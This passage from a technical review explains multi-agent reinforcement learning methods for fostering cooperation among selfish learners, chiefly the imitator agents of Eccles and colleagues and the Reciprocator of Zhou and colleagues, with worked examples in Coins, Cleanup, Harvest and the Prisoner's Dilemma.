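Forgiveness requires a decay factor below 1. With a factor of exactly 1, the innovator's score after one theft would stay at −1 for the rest of the episode, and the imitator would gain by bringing it back to 0, however long ago the theft was.

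The imitator has to react within the episode for the innovator to learn that its own behaviour caused the reaction. A memory of roughly 20 steps is short enough for that. But a graded response is harder for the innovator to interpret than a sudden switch from cooperation to defection, especially when the imitator has to wait for a coin. Eccles and colleagues suggest that an imitator could respond more sharply if it matched the highest and lowest values of the innovator's recent niceness instead of a decaying sum, but they did not try this.

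Niceness is the requirement that the matching reward does least to guarantee. Eccles and colleagues want imitators not to behave antisocially at the start of training, because the innovator may otherwise never discover that cooperation is beneficial. In Coins, both players begin an episode with a score of zero, which means that nobody has stolen, and an imitator that steals first is penalized for the difference. But in Cleanup, a score of zero means that nobody has cleaned the river, so an imitator that waits for the innovator to clean first matches it perfectly. Tit-for-tat has a rule that its first move must be cooperative, and the matching reward has no equivalent.

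### Keeping the imitator close to the innovator's policy

To keep the imitator away from actions on which the niceness network has little data, Eccles and colleagues also train the network to predict the innovator's policy, and penalise the imitator for departing from that prediction:

L = c_KL × Σ πᵢₘ(a|s) log[πᵢₘ(a|s) / π̂ᵢₙᵥ(a|s)]

Here πᵢₘ is the imitator's policy and π̂ᵢₙᵥ is the innovator's predicted policy. The sum over the possible actions a in state s is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two policies are identical. The weight c_KL was 0.03 in Coins and 0.1 in Cleanup and Harvest.

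This term is part of the training loss (the quantity the learning algorithm is designed to reduce), not the reward. It acts directly on the probabilities in each state, whereas the matching reward influences the policy through the consequences of actions.

The KL divergence is not symmetric, so its direction matters. Suppose an agent can either clean or not clean. If the innovator cleans 1% of the time and the imitator 50%, the divergence is 1.61. If the imitator cleans 1% of the time and the innovator 50%, it is 0.64. The term therefore penalizes the imitator more for often doing something the innovator almost never does than for rarely doing something the innovator often does. This suits its purpose of discouraging actions that are rare for the innovator.

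The term has a drawback when the innovator is selfish. If the innovator almost never cleans, the term discourages the imitator from cleaning, which reinforces the matching reward's tendency to move the imitator towards the innovator's level of cooperation.

Imitators with hand-coded metrics don't use the KL term. Their formula scores an action correctly however rarely the innovator takes it.

### What happens in Cleanup without each part

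To find out which part produces cooperation, Eccles and colleagues trained niceness-network imitators in Cleanup with one part removed at a time:

| Matching reward | KL term | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Cooperation |
| No | Yes | No better than selfish agents |
| Yes | No | Cooperation, but less consistently across random seeds |

A random seed determines the chance events in a training run, such as the network's initial weights, so results that vary across seeds depend partly on luck.

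The KL term failed on its own even though the imitators still copied the innovator. They learned its habits over many episodes but did not react to what it had just done. If the innovator cleaned the river, the others would clean no more in that episode than if it had stayed in the apple field, so its own reward gave it no reason to clean. The conference abstract by Eccles and colleagues accordingly calls the imitation of niceness "the crucial component" of the model.

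The paper attributes the inconsistent runs to the imitator's policy sometimes drifting away from the innovator's, which makes the niceness score unreliable. The metric-matching imitators provide some support for this, since they also achieved cooperation in Cleanup without a KL term. This suggests that the term compensates for weaknesses in the learned score and that reciprocity itself doesn't require it. The ablation covers only Cleanup, so the KL term may matter more or less in the other games.

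### Matching does not favour cooperation

The main limitation of the matching reward is that it depends only on the difference between two scores. In Cleanup, the penalty is zero whether the innovator and the imitator both have a score of 15 or neither has ever cleaned. Apart from the game's own rewards, an imitator therefore gains no more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection.

If the group is stuck in mutual defection, the matching reward makes it harder for an imitator to start the move to cooperation. An imitator that starts cleaning alone gives up apples and also receives a penalty for being more cooperative than the innovator.

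Any increase in cooperation therefore has to start with the innovator. Suppose an agent gives up one apple to clean the river, and this produces three extra apples, which the five players share equally. An innovator that cleans alone gets back 0.6 of an apple and is worse off. But if the four imitators match it, the group gives up five apples and produces fifteen, so each player gets three back and gains two overall. The innovator therefore has a selfish reason to clean as long as the imitators follow.

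To learn this, the innovator has to clean sometimes, even by accident, and the imitators must already respond when it does. That may depend on whether the innovator or the imitators learn faster. If an innovator gives up cleaning early in training, its score stays at zero, and the imitators can match it perfectly by never cleaning. They then never practice following an innovator that cleans, and the innovator has no evidence that anyone would follow. The experiments show that groups can avoid this trap, but the matching reward does not guarantee that they will.

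The problem is starker without an environment reward. In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) point out that two agents rewarded only for matching each other can both get the maximum reward by doing nothing. Their agents move around a circle and receive a signal when they cross each other, a fixed object or a displaced "shadow" of the other agent. Fernando and colleagues replaced the matching penalty with two positive rewards, one for repeating a pattern of crossings that the other agent has just produced and one for producing a pattern that the other then repeats. Doing nothing now earns no reward, and the agents learned to interact mostly with each other. But the rewards favour activity whether or not it helps the other agent, so in a social dilemma two agents could presumably earn them by taking turns harming each other.

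Economists had met a related problem much earlier. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, models people who want to help those who are kind to them and hurt those who are unkind. Each player's utility is:

Uᵢ = πᵢ + f̃ⱼ(1 + fᵢ)

Here πᵢ is the player's material payoff, fᵢ is how kind the player is to the partner, and f̃ⱼ is how kind the player believes the partner is to the player. Kindness is positive if a player gives the other more than an equitable share and negative if it gives less.

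Rabin applies this to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 4X for mutual cooperation and X for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 6X and the cooperator gets 0. If X is below ¼, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing its choice alone. Each regards the other as kind and repays it by giving up the extra 2X it could get by defecting. But mutual defection is an equilibrium for every positive X, because each player regards the other as unkind, and defecting both hurts the other and maximizes its own material payoff.

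The second term of Rabin's utility, however, is worth +0.75 to each player under mutual cooperation and −0.25 under mutual defection, whereas the matching penalty is zero in both. Rabin's players would therefore prefer the cooperative equilibrium even if the material payoffs were the same. Neither player can reach that equilibrium alone, so making reciprocators dislike mutual defection would not by itself get them out of it.

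Eccles and colleagues proposed, but did not test, training groups made up only of imitators, in which every agent adjusts to the others. They thought that such groups might behave more like people in public goods games, and that the agents might cope better with human partners. Each imitator would still receive an environment reward, so one of them could in principle learn to lead as the innovator does. But unlike the innovator, it would receive a matching penalty until the others caught up, so it is unclear whether the group would escape mutual defection.

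## What selfish learners do when trained beside imitators

In 2019, Eccles and colleagues trained innovators beside imitators in Coins, Cleanup and Harvest, and compared them with groups of only selfish learners. In all three games, the groups with imitators earned more, and the innovator became more cooperative even though its own reward function never changed. According to the conference abstract, every agent, including the innovator, did better than in a selfish group. The researchers plotted the returns as learning curves and gave few numbers in the text, so the direction of these effects is clearer than their size.

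### Coins

One innovator and one imitator played games of 500 steps, in which a pair that never steals can earn about 50 in total.

Both kinds of imitator did better than the selfish pairs in total reward and in the share of coins collected by their owners. Throughout training, the imitators collected coins in a pattern close to the innovator's.

Neither kind reached the near-perfect cooperation of approximate Markov tit-for-tat, the planning method of Lerer and Peysakhovich. Eccles and colleagues give no numerical comparison because they had rebuilt the game. Raw scores would have been misleading, since two cooperators in Lerer and Peysakhovich's version earned 136 between them, far above the rebuilt game's maximum of about 50. Eccles and colleagues think planning did better because switching abruptly between two policies gives the partner a clearer signal than a graded response does.

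Another possible reason is that imitators in Coins have few chances to punish theft. A theft earns the innovator 1. If the imitator retaliates, the innovator loses 2, or 3 if it would otherwise have collected that coin itself. The innovator therefore gains from stealing unless doing so raises the chance of retaliation by somewhere between a third and a half. But a new coin of the innovator's colour has only about an even chance of appearing in time for the imitator to retaliate. Coins already on the board improve the imitator's chances, and the innovator can reduce them by reaching its own coins first. So even an imitator that retaliates whenever it can may give the innovator only a slight reason to stop stealing.

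### Cleanup

In Cleanup, one innovator played with four imitators for 1,000 steps. With either kind of imitator, the group cleaned and earned much more than a selfish group. The players also shared the cleaning roughly equally, though groups can do well in this game without doing so. In CleanUp-Lite, a smaller version for two players, Morri and colleagues found that QMIX, an algorithm that maximises the players' total reward, produced a high total but a very unequal split.

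In a typical episode that Eccles and colleagues describe, the innovator goes to the river from time to time to clean, and several niceness-network imitators join it. This regular cleaning keeps apples available throughout the episode.

The imitators' short memory helps explain why the innovator has to keep returning to clean. Under the hand-coded metric, the innovator's score halves within about 14 steps once it stops cleaning, and the imitators' incentive to clean fades with it. New waste appears on about half of all steps, so the group has to remove one piece every two steps on average to keep the amount of waste steady. That would take up much of one player's time, but five players sharing the work equally would each need to remove only one piece every ten steps.

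It is less clear how the imitators know when to follow. An imitator in the apple field may be too far away to see the innovator cleaning, and the published description of the policy network does not list the niceness scores among its inputs. The imitator may have learned to follow when it sees the innovator leave, which would fit the pattern of joint trips, but Eccles and colleagues did not test this.

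### Harvest

Harvest also had one innovator, four imitators and 1,000 steps. At first, both the selfish groups and the groups with imitators earned less as they got better at picking apples. Returns later rose again in the groups with imitators but never recovered in the selfish groups.

Sustainability rose along with returns in these groups. Eccles and colleagues define it as the average time of picking as a fraction of the episode, so evenly spread picking would score 0.5. The selfish groups scored 0.1. The measure would mean little without the returns because it depends only on timing, and a group that picked very few apples at regular intervals would also score 0.5.

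The recovery was not entirely secure. In a typical episode with niceness-network imitators, the innovator collects apples without stripping the patches and the imitators try to match it, but the group still comes fairly close to running out. Eccles and colleagues suggest that harmful actions are easier to identify when apples are scarce, because each agent's actions then affect the others more. If they are right, the network's information is poorest while apples are plentiful and improves as they run low.

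Equality stayed high throughout training, which Eccles and colleagues take as a sign that the imitators were matching the innovator. This is weak evidence, because five selfish agents that are equally good at picking apples could also strip the patches and end up with equal shares.

### Why selfishness stops paying

An innovator changes its behaviour because the imitators copy its selfish acts within the same episode, so selfishness lowers its own return.

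In the larger games, the imitators don't have to match the innovator exactly. In the earlier example, where cleaning costs one apple and produces three for five players to share, an innovator that cleans alone gets back 0.6 of an apple. If each of the four imitators does a fraction f of the extra cleaning that the innovator does, the innovator gets back:

0.6 × (1 + 4f)

When f is above one sixth, this is more than the one apple the innovator gave up. Four imitators can therefore make cleaning worthwhile even if they respond weakly. In Coins, the innovator has only one partner, so a weak response is harder to make up for.

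A larger group also doesn't weaken the incentive to clean, as long as everyone else imitates the cleaner. If cleaning still produces three apples for each one given up, an agent that cleans alone in a group of ten gets back only 0.3 of an apple. But if the other nine match it exactly, it gets back three, the same as in a group of five.

Eccles and colleagues compare the innovator to a leader whose generosity spreads to its followers. They cite an evolutionary argument that natural selection favours altruism in individuals who influence others this way. However, the innovator leads because the designers programmed the imitators to match it. The experiments don't show who would lead if no agent were given that role, or whether the group would cooperate if two selfish innovators behaved differently.

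### Hand-coded and learned scores

In Cleanup, the imitators with niceness networks nearly matched the final performance of those with a hand-coded metric. In Harvest, the hand-coded metric led to higher returns and better sustainability after less training. Eccles and colleagues stopped the hand-coded runs in Harvest once they were consistently ahead, to save computing time, so the final gap could be larger or smaller.

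They say the speeds differ because the hand-coded metric specifies from the start what counts as cooperation, whereas an imitator with a niceness network has to learn this. Until it does, its responses give the innovator a confusing signal.

This probably accounts for some of the difference, but in Harvest the learning rates differed as well as the matching weights:

| | Cleanup, hand-coded | Cleanup, learned | Harvest, hand-coded | Harvest, learned |
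|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching weight | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |

The learning rate controls how much an agent changes its policy after each batch of experience. In Harvest, the hand-coded runs used a learning rate five times as high as the niceness network runs and a matching weight 30 times as high, and either difference could have made cooperation emerge sooner. Eccles and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each case, so the niceness network might have done worse with the higher values. Cleanup is the fairer comparison because both kinds of run used the same learning rate and matching weight, and there the learned score did almost as well as the hand-coded one.

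### Measuring influence with a graph network

If the imitators respond to the innovator, its behaviour should help predict theirs. Eccles and colleagues tested this in Cleanup by training a graph network to predict the players' next actions from recordings of their games.

The network treats every player, apple and piece of waste as a node, and connects each node to every other. It receives their positions, whether each apple or piece of waste is present, and each player's type, orientation, last action and last reward. From these it computes a list of 32 numbers for each connection, or edge. The norm of an edge is the length of this list when treated as a vector, and Eccles and colleagues use it to measure how much one player influences another. The average norms were:

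| Group | Innovator to imitator | Imitator to innovator | Imitator to imitator | Selfish agent to selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All selfish | – | – | – | 0.27 |
| Hand-coded metric | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.28 | – |
| Niceness network | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.22 | – |

The innovator's influence on the imitators was more than three times as large as the influence between any other pair of players when the imitators used the hand-coded metric, and about 1.6 times as large when they used the niceness network. With the niceness network, it was only modestly higher than the influence of 0.27 between selfish agents.

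Comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows, because Eccles and colleagues used more than one graph network, and networks trained to predict actions may scale their edges differently. They also report no margins of error. Even so, the two kinds of group had very different norms but similar returns in Cleanup, so a high norm is evidently not necessary for a high return.

The method comes from *Relational Forward Models for Multi-Agent Learning* (Tacchetti, Song and colleagues, 2018), which demonstrated it in a version of Stag Hunt. Agents in this game can pick apples alone, but it takes two to catch a stag. The norm of the edge from an apple or stag to an agent helped predict whether the agent would move towards or away from that object. The norm of the edge between two agents was higher just before they caught a stag together than just after.

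Tacchetti and colleagues also found that the norm between agents was higher when apples were scarce and the agents were competing for them. The norm therefore measures how strongly one agent affects another's behaviour, but not whether the effect helps or harms. To tell which, they trained a second network to predict each agent's return and compared its predictions with and without information about the other agent. Eccles and colleagues report only the norms for predicting behaviour.

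The norm also doesn't prove that the innovator causes the imitators to act. Eccles and colleagues interpret it as Granger causality, which means that one player's past behaviour improves predictions of another's. Suppose all five players go to the river when it gets dirty, and the innovator usually notices first. Its movements would then help predict the other players' movements even if they ignored it. The graph network also receives the position of the waste, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it. A more direct test would be to make the innovator either clean or stay in the apple field, and see whether the imitators behave differently.

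### Removing the imitators

Eccles and colleagues also tested whether an innovator would stay cooperative without imitators. They took one that had trained with four imitators in Cleanup, put several copies of it in the game together and let them keep learning. The copies quickly became more selfish, and both cleaning and returns fell.

Eccles and colleagues conclude that reciprocity was necessary to sustain cooperation in this game as well as to find it. One would expect this from agents trained only to maximize their own reward. The innovator learned to clean beside imitators because cleaning increased its reward in their company. Once no other agent followed its example, it lost more reward by cleaning than it gained, so it unlearned the policy.

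The test replaced all the imitators at once, so it doesn't show how many a group needs. In the earlier example with five players, one imitator that matched the innovator exactly would be enough to make cleaning worthwhile for the innovator, which would get back 1.2 apples for each one it gave up. Replacing the imitators one by one would show whether cooperation declines gradually or collapses at some point.

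Another useful test would be to freeze the trained imitators so that they stop learning, then pair them with a new selfish learner. Morri and colleagues ran this kind of test in 2026 on their own reciprocating agent, which has no added reward. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two selfish learners together earned 2 per round out of a possible 6. A selfish learner and a frozen reciprocating agent together earned 5.99, and the result was the same when both agents learned at once.

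The gain was much smaller in CleanUp-Lite, where Morri and colleagues tested only agents that were learning at the same time. Selfish pairs earned 14 ± 5 in total, compared with 16 ± 2 for a selfish learner and a partner that retaliated. With a partner that always cooperated, the total was slightly higher, at 18 ± 5, although all three ranges overlap. These results don't contradict the 2019 results in Cleanup, which came from a different method and a larger game. They do show that an agent can teach a selfish partner to cooperate almost perfectly in the Prisoner's Dilemma and still have little effect in a game where cooperating means cleaning a river.

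### Unfamiliar partners

The innovators in the 2019 experiments learned alongside the same imitators they had to cooperate with. Each could adapt to the other's habits, including habits that a stranger would not share. Eccles and colleagues do not report pairing an innovator with imitators from a different training run, or either kind of agent with a human, so it is unclear how much of the cooperation would persist with new partners.

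Melting Pot, a collection of games for testing how agents behave with unfamiliar partners, includes scenarios that could help answer this. Some of its Cleanup scenarios contain "reciprocators", bots that clean the river when others do. (These are unrelated to the Reciprocators of Zhou and colleagues.) *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes one way to build bots with complex behaviour, which is to train an agent to pursue several simple goals and then write rules for switching between them.

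One scenario in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) shows how a selfish visitor could take advantage of such bots. Two visitors join five "suspicious" reciprocators, which never clean first. Once enough players have cleaned at the start of the episode, the bots see each other cleaning and carry on, so the visitors can spend the rest of the episode eating. (The description says that at least three visitors have to clean, although there are only two, so one of the numbers is presumably a mistake.)

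The imitators in Eccles et al. don't have this weakness, because each one matches the innovator and ignores how much the other imitators clean. If the innovator stops cleaning, its score falls and all four imitators have a reason to stop too. But this works only if the imitators, or the system that trains them, can identify the innovator. In a group of strangers, a designer would first have to decide whom the imitators should match to get the same protection.

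### Later work

The 2019 experiments appear to have no published replication and no public code. Later researchers have mostly cited the imitators without running them. Morri and colleagues discuss them as related work but leave them out of their comparisons. The tournament tables in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) include Zhou and colleagues' Reciprocator but no imitator. The evidence that imitators can make selfish learners cooperate therefore comes from one team's experiments.

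The closest later experiment is by Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, two of whom also worked on the 2019 paper. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, had already published an earlier version. Their groups in Cleanup have no innovator. Instead, every agent receives a penalty for cleaning more or less than the group average:

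penalty = α × (shortfall below the average) + β × (excess above the average)

Each agent's α was between 2.4 and 3.0 and its β between 0.16 and 0.20, so the penalty for doing less than the average was about 15 times the penalty for doing more by the same amount. Suppose one of five agents removes five pieces of waste and the others remove none, for an average of one. With α at 2.7 and β at 0.18, the cleaner gets a penalty of 0.72 and each of the others gets 2.7. If the penalty were instead the squared distance from the average, as in a group where everyone imitated everyone else, the cleaner would get 16 and each of the others would get 1.

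The lopsided penalty therefore greatly reduces what an agent loses by cleaning first. Groups of these agents learned to cooperate when each could see how much every other player had recently cleaned. This is encouraging for groups without a designated leader, but it doesn't show that the symmetric matching reward would work in such a group. It also doesn't show what a selfish learner would do there, since every agent had the penalty.

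The 2025 paper also compares the agents with people. In both human and agent groups, players cleaned and earned more when they could identify each other and track each other's contributions than when they were anonymous. The successful groups took turns at the river, whereas the 2019 imitators joined the innovator on its trips.

Hughes and colleagues argue that anonymity should not affect the 2019 imitators, because these players respond to how much others clean, not who cleans. This is doubtful, since each imitator's reward depends on how much one particular player cleans. If all the players looked alike, the training system could still calculate the reward, but an imitator that saw a player heading for the river could not tell whether it was the innovator or another imitator. In the video that accompanies the 2019 paper, every player has its own colour.

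## The reward for repaying help and harm

The Reciprocator of Zhou and colleagues earns a reward for raising its partner's return if the partner has helped it, and for lowering that return if the partner has harmed it. An imitator, by contrast, avoids a penalty by behaving about as well as the innovator does. The Reciprocator's aim is opponent shaping, which means acting to steer what another agent learns. A partner that learns from its own rewards will repeat actions that tend to come before a high return. If the Reciprocator reliably returns both help and harm, the partner should gradually become more helpful.

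An ordinary learner has little incentive to influence what its partner learns. The partner changes its policy only between episodes, while the learner credits each action only with rewards from the same episode. If the learner gives up a coin now and its partner behaves better in later episodes, that action gets no credit for the benefit. The reciprocal reward gives the learner an immediate incentive to respond to its partner's actions. Unlike some other opponent-shaping methods, the Reciprocator doesn't predict how the partner's learning rule will react or train over long sequences of episodes.

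### The balance and the reward

The Reciprocator keeps a running total called the influence balance, B:

B(t) = B(t−1) + VI(partner on Reciprocator) − VI(Reciprocator on partner)

VI is value influence, measured against what each player does on average. A positive balance means that the Reciprocator has received more help than it has given. Its reciprocal reward on each step is:

r(t) = B(t−1) × VI(Reciprocator on partner)

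The reward is positive when the two factors have the same sign. The formula uses the balance from before the step, which makes sense because both players move at once and the agent can respond only to what its partner has already done. (In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, the released code passed a check that this published formula failed, so the two evidently differ.)

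Suppose the balance is zero and the partner does something that helps the Reciprocator by 2, or harms it by 2, and then has no further influence. The table shows what the Reciprocator earns if it responds in steps of 1:

| Partner's act | Response | Balance before | Reward | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help worth 2 | Helps by 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| | Helps by 1 again | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| | Helps by 1 again | 0 | 0 | −1 |
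| Harm worth 2 | Harms by 1 | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| | Harms by 1 again | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| | Harms by 1 again | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Reciprocator loses reward when it responds the wrong way. If it harms its partner by 1 while the balance is 2, it loses 2 and the balance rises to 3. If it helps by 1 while the balance is −2, it also loses 2, and the balance falls to −3.

Zhou and colleagues took the idea of a running total from Lerer and Peysakhovich, whose agent adds up how much its partner has gained by departing from cooperation. The Reciprocator instead adds up the partner's effect on its own return. A partner that harms the Reciprocator without profiting would therefore lower this total, but would add nothing to the total in the older method.

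Because the balance doesn't decay, the Reciprocator can also wait for a chance to respond, such as the next coin of the partner's colour in Coins.

### Why repayment reduces the balance

Without the subtraction, one favour worth 2 would leave the balance at 2 indefinitely, and the Reciprocator would earn 2 every time it helped by 1. After one offence, it would likewise be rewarded for punishing the offender until the game ended. Zhou and colleagues subtract the Reciprocator's own influence so that repaying help or harm can bring the balance back to zero.

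The subtraction also gives two Reciprocators a way to stop retaliating. If they estimate influence in the same way, their balances are equal and opposite. When one harms the other by 2, the victim's balance falls to −2 and the offender's rises to 2. If the victim then harms the offender by 2 while the offender does nothing, both balances return to zero. By contrast, two tit-for-tat players would keep answering each other's defections after a single lapse.

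This works less well if both respond at once. If the victim retaliates by 2 on the same step that the offender makes amends by 2, the victim's balance rises from −2 to 2 and the offender's falls from 2 to −2. Their balances have swapped, and the same thing can happen again on the next step.

The formula also doesn't limit repayment to the amount owed. With a balance of 2, helping by 3 in one step earns 6, even though it leaves a balance of −1. Helping by 2 in one step earns 4, or 3 if the help is split into two steps of 1.

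The reward has a loophole, at least in theory, because an agent can return more help or harm than it received. An agent with a balance of zero can help a passive partner by 1, which earns nothing and moves the balance to −1. It can then harm the partner by 1, which earns 1 and returns the balance to zero. By repeating these two steps, it keeps earning a reward for reciprocity although the partner has done nothing. In practice, the baseline should limit how long this works, because actions the agent takes predictably no longer count as influence. Zhou and colleagues do not report any agent behaving this way.

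### The weight on the reciprocal reward

During training, the Reciprocator multiplies the reciprocal reward by a fixed weight and adds it to the environment reward. Zhou and colleagues chose the weights by hand, using 5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 1 in Coins.

Their Prisoner's Dilemma gives each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Compared with defecting, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2.

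Counting only effects in the current round, cooperating therefore brings 5 × 2 × B more reciprocal reward than defecting. When the balance B is above 0.1, this exceeds the reward of 1 that the agent gives up by cooperating. In Coins, an agent that leaves its partner's coin alone gives up a reward of 1 and spares the partner a loss of 2, so with a weight of 1 the balance has to be above 0.5 for the same to hold.

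When the balance is zero, the reciprocal reward favours neither choice, and the environment reward favours defecting. So the Reciprocator, like the imitator, has no built-in reason to cooperate first. It depends on early, more or less random behaviour to move the balance away from zero.

The right weight also depends on the size of the game's rewards. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) show in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* that incentives of a fixed size become too weak when environment rewards grow and can become too strong when they shrink. They did not test Reciprocators, for which a fixed weight should be too large when rewards grow and too small when they shrink. If every reward in a game doubles, the balance and the influence both double, so their product quadruples while the environment reward doubles. A designer would have to halve the weight to keep the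 same trade-off.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a hand-set weight may poorly balance influencing the partner against earning immediate reward. They suggest adjusting the weight during training according to how well reciprocation is working, but leave this to future work.

### How the Reciprocator trains

In Coins and one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an episode is a batch of 2,048 games played in parallel for 32 steps each. Training repeats these steps:

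1. The Reciprocator plays an episode. It stores its own experience in one memory, and both players' actions and rewards in a replay buffer that can hold several episodes.
2. Every k episodes, it uses random samples from the buffer to update its target networks, which estimate value influence and stay fixed between updates.
3. It goes back through the latest episode, calculates the reciprocal reward for every step and adds it to the environment reward.
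4. It updates its policy, using advantages that now reflect both rewards.
5. It clears its own experience but keeps the replay buffer.

For the fourth step, the Reciprocator uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that reuses each batch of experience several times but limits how far the policy can move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Reciprocator goes through each batch 10 times, and changing an action's probability by more than 10% of its previous value in an update brings no additional benefit. In Coins, it goes through each batch 40 times, with a limit of 15%.

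The algorithm calculates the balance only after the episode, so the policy can't take it as an input. Instead, the agent has to learn which situations tend to go with a positive or negative balance. In Coins, its network has a memory that can help it track earlier thefts and favours. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it observes only the previous round, so it can learn a rule like tit-for-tat but can't respond to a longer history.

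It is unclear whether the balance carries over from one episode to the next. The published algorithm sets it to zero before the first episode and never resets it. But Zhou and colleagues describe the balance as a record of history within an episode, which suggests it starts from zero each time.

### Why the baselines change slowly

Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for updating the target networks slowly, the first of which is stability. Value influence depends on both players' policies, so the reciprocal reward would otherwise change whenever either policy did. Holding the networks fixed for a while lets PPO treat the reciprocal reward much like any other reward.

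The second reason is that a partner could otherwise manipulate the baseline it is judged against. Suppose a partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma has been cooperating 90% of the time and drops to 10%. If the Reciprocator updated its baseline using only the latest episode before scoring that episode, the partner's average influence would immediately be zero.

With a buffer of four episodes, the old behaviour continues to count for a while. If we consider only immediate payoffs and assume that the baseline is an even average over the buffer, the partner's average influence per round is:

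| Episode after the change | Cooperation rate in the buffer | Partner's average influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | −1.2 |
| 2 | 50% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 30% | −0.4 |
| 4 | 10% | 0 |

The partner's defections therefore count against it for three episodes. The same delay applies if the partner later returns to its earlier rate of cooperating 90% of the time, for which it gets credits of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4.

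The experiments slowed the baselines in different ways:

| | Prisoner's Dilemma, exact | Prisoner's Dilemma, sampled | Coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes in the buffer | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Episodes between updates (k) | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Weight on the reciprocal reward | 5 | 5 | 1 |

In the exact version, agents calculate their expected returns from a formula instead of playing out rounds. In the sampled version, the buffer holds a single episode, so the only delay comes from waiting three episodes between target network updates. In Coins, the Reciprocator updates its target networks after every episode and relies instead on the buffer to preserve older behaviour.

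"Slowly" therefore means over a few episodes in the sampled games, in experiments that ran for up to 500. This delay may be enough against a naive learner that changes gradually and doesn't try to manipulate the baseline. A partner with a model of the baseline could wait out the delay. Zhou and colleagues don't compare fast and slow baselines, so their results don't show how much protection the delay provides.

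### Cycles of cooperation and exploitation

In the sampled Prisoner's Dilemma, Zhou and colleagues found that a Reciprocator could consistently get a naive learner to cooperate, but that its own rate of cooperation rose and fell. They illustrate this with one representative run and explain it as a cycle:

1. At first, the naive learner's moves are hard to predict and have a large measured influence. The strong reciprocal reward leads the Reciprocator to learn something like tit-for-tat, and the naive learner becomes more cooperative.
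2. As the naive learner becomes predictable, its influence fades towards zero. The environment reward begins to dominate, and the Reciprocator starts to exploit its partner.
3. Exploitation has a negative influence on the partner, which makes the reciprocal reward negative. The naive learner also starts to defect more.
4. The Reciprocator returns to cooperation, and positive reciprocal rewards reinforce the change until the partner becomes predictable again.

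The balance formula helps explain how exploitation starts. Suppose a game starts with a balance of zero and both players always cooperate. Neither has any measured influence, so the balance stays at zero. The Reciprocator can then defect once, gaining 1 from the environment and losing nothing in reciprocal reward. But this defection has an influence of −2, and subtracting it raises the balance to 2. A second defection would reduce its reciprocal reward by 5 × 2 × 2 = 20, far more than the 1 it would gain from the environment.

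Exploitation can still spread over several episodes because the Reciprocator also measures its own actions against a baseline of its usual behavior. As it defects more often, the baseline shifts toward defection, so each defection counts as less harmful and the penalty shrinks. But cooperating now counts as unusually helpful, so it earns a large reward whenever the balance is positive.

The naive learner's part in the reversal is harder to explain. Zhou and colleagues write that its more frequent defections increase its influence on the Reciprocator. But defections are harmful, so while they can increase the size of that influence, they should make it negative. That would lower the balance and favour retaliation over cooperation. More likely, the naive learner becomes less predictable, so its cooperative moves count as help again and its defections count as harm. The Reciprocator then earns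 more by responding differently to each, as tit-for-tat does.

Zhou and colleagues also observed that the reciprocal reward matched the rate at which cooperation was changing, and took this as a sign that the reward drives the cycles. The baseline could produce the same pattern. Suppose the balance is 2 and the Reciprocator cooperates half the time. Cooperating has an influence of +1 and gives a reward of 2, while defecting has an influence of −1 and gives a reward of −2. The average reward is zero, but the agent still learns to cooperate more because cooperating gives the higher reward.

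If the agent's cooperation rate then rises to 90% before the baseline catches up, the reciprocal reward averages 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6. Once the baseline catches up, the average returns to zero. At a positive balance, the average reward is therefore above zero only while the agent is more cooperative than it used to be, so a low average isn't evidence that the agent has stopped reciprocating. The reward can both cause a change in cooperation and result from it, so the fact that they rise together doesn't show which causes the other.

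Zhou and colleagues see some benefit in a reward that fades when the partner's policy stays the same for several episodes, because it keeps the agent from giving up its own return to influence a partner that isn't changing. This makes sense when the partner always defects, but when the partner reliably cooperates, the fading reward removes the Reciprocator's reason to keep cooperating, which starts the exploitation.

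### Compared with the matching reward

A Reciprocator earns a positive reward for punishing its partner, whereas an imitator retaliates only to reduce a penalty. The Reciprocator's reward can exceed what it lost through the partner's offence. In the worked example, the Reciprocator loses 2 through the offence. It then punishes the partner twice, by 1 each time, and earns a total of 3, or 15 with the weight used in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

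The formula alone could therefore reward mutual retaliation more than uneventful cooperation. The baseline again counteracts this, because players who retaliate predictably have no measured influence on each other. Zhou and colleagues report runs that moved towards cooperation, but they do not examine whether a Reciprocator would ever provoke a partner in order to punish it.

Like the matching reward, the reciprocal reward doesn't favour cooperation for its own sake. Repaying help worth 2 earns exactly as much as punishing harm worth 2. The preference for cooperation arises because the partner learns to be more helpful when its help is rewarded and its harm is punished. If the partner doesn't learn, or can't connect the Reciprocator's response with its own earlier action, this preference disappears.

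The designs also differ in what counts as repayment. In Cleanup, an imitator with a hand-coded metric has to clean the river to match an innovator that cleans it. A Reciprocator can repay its partner with any action that raises the partner's return, such as leaving apples for it to pick.

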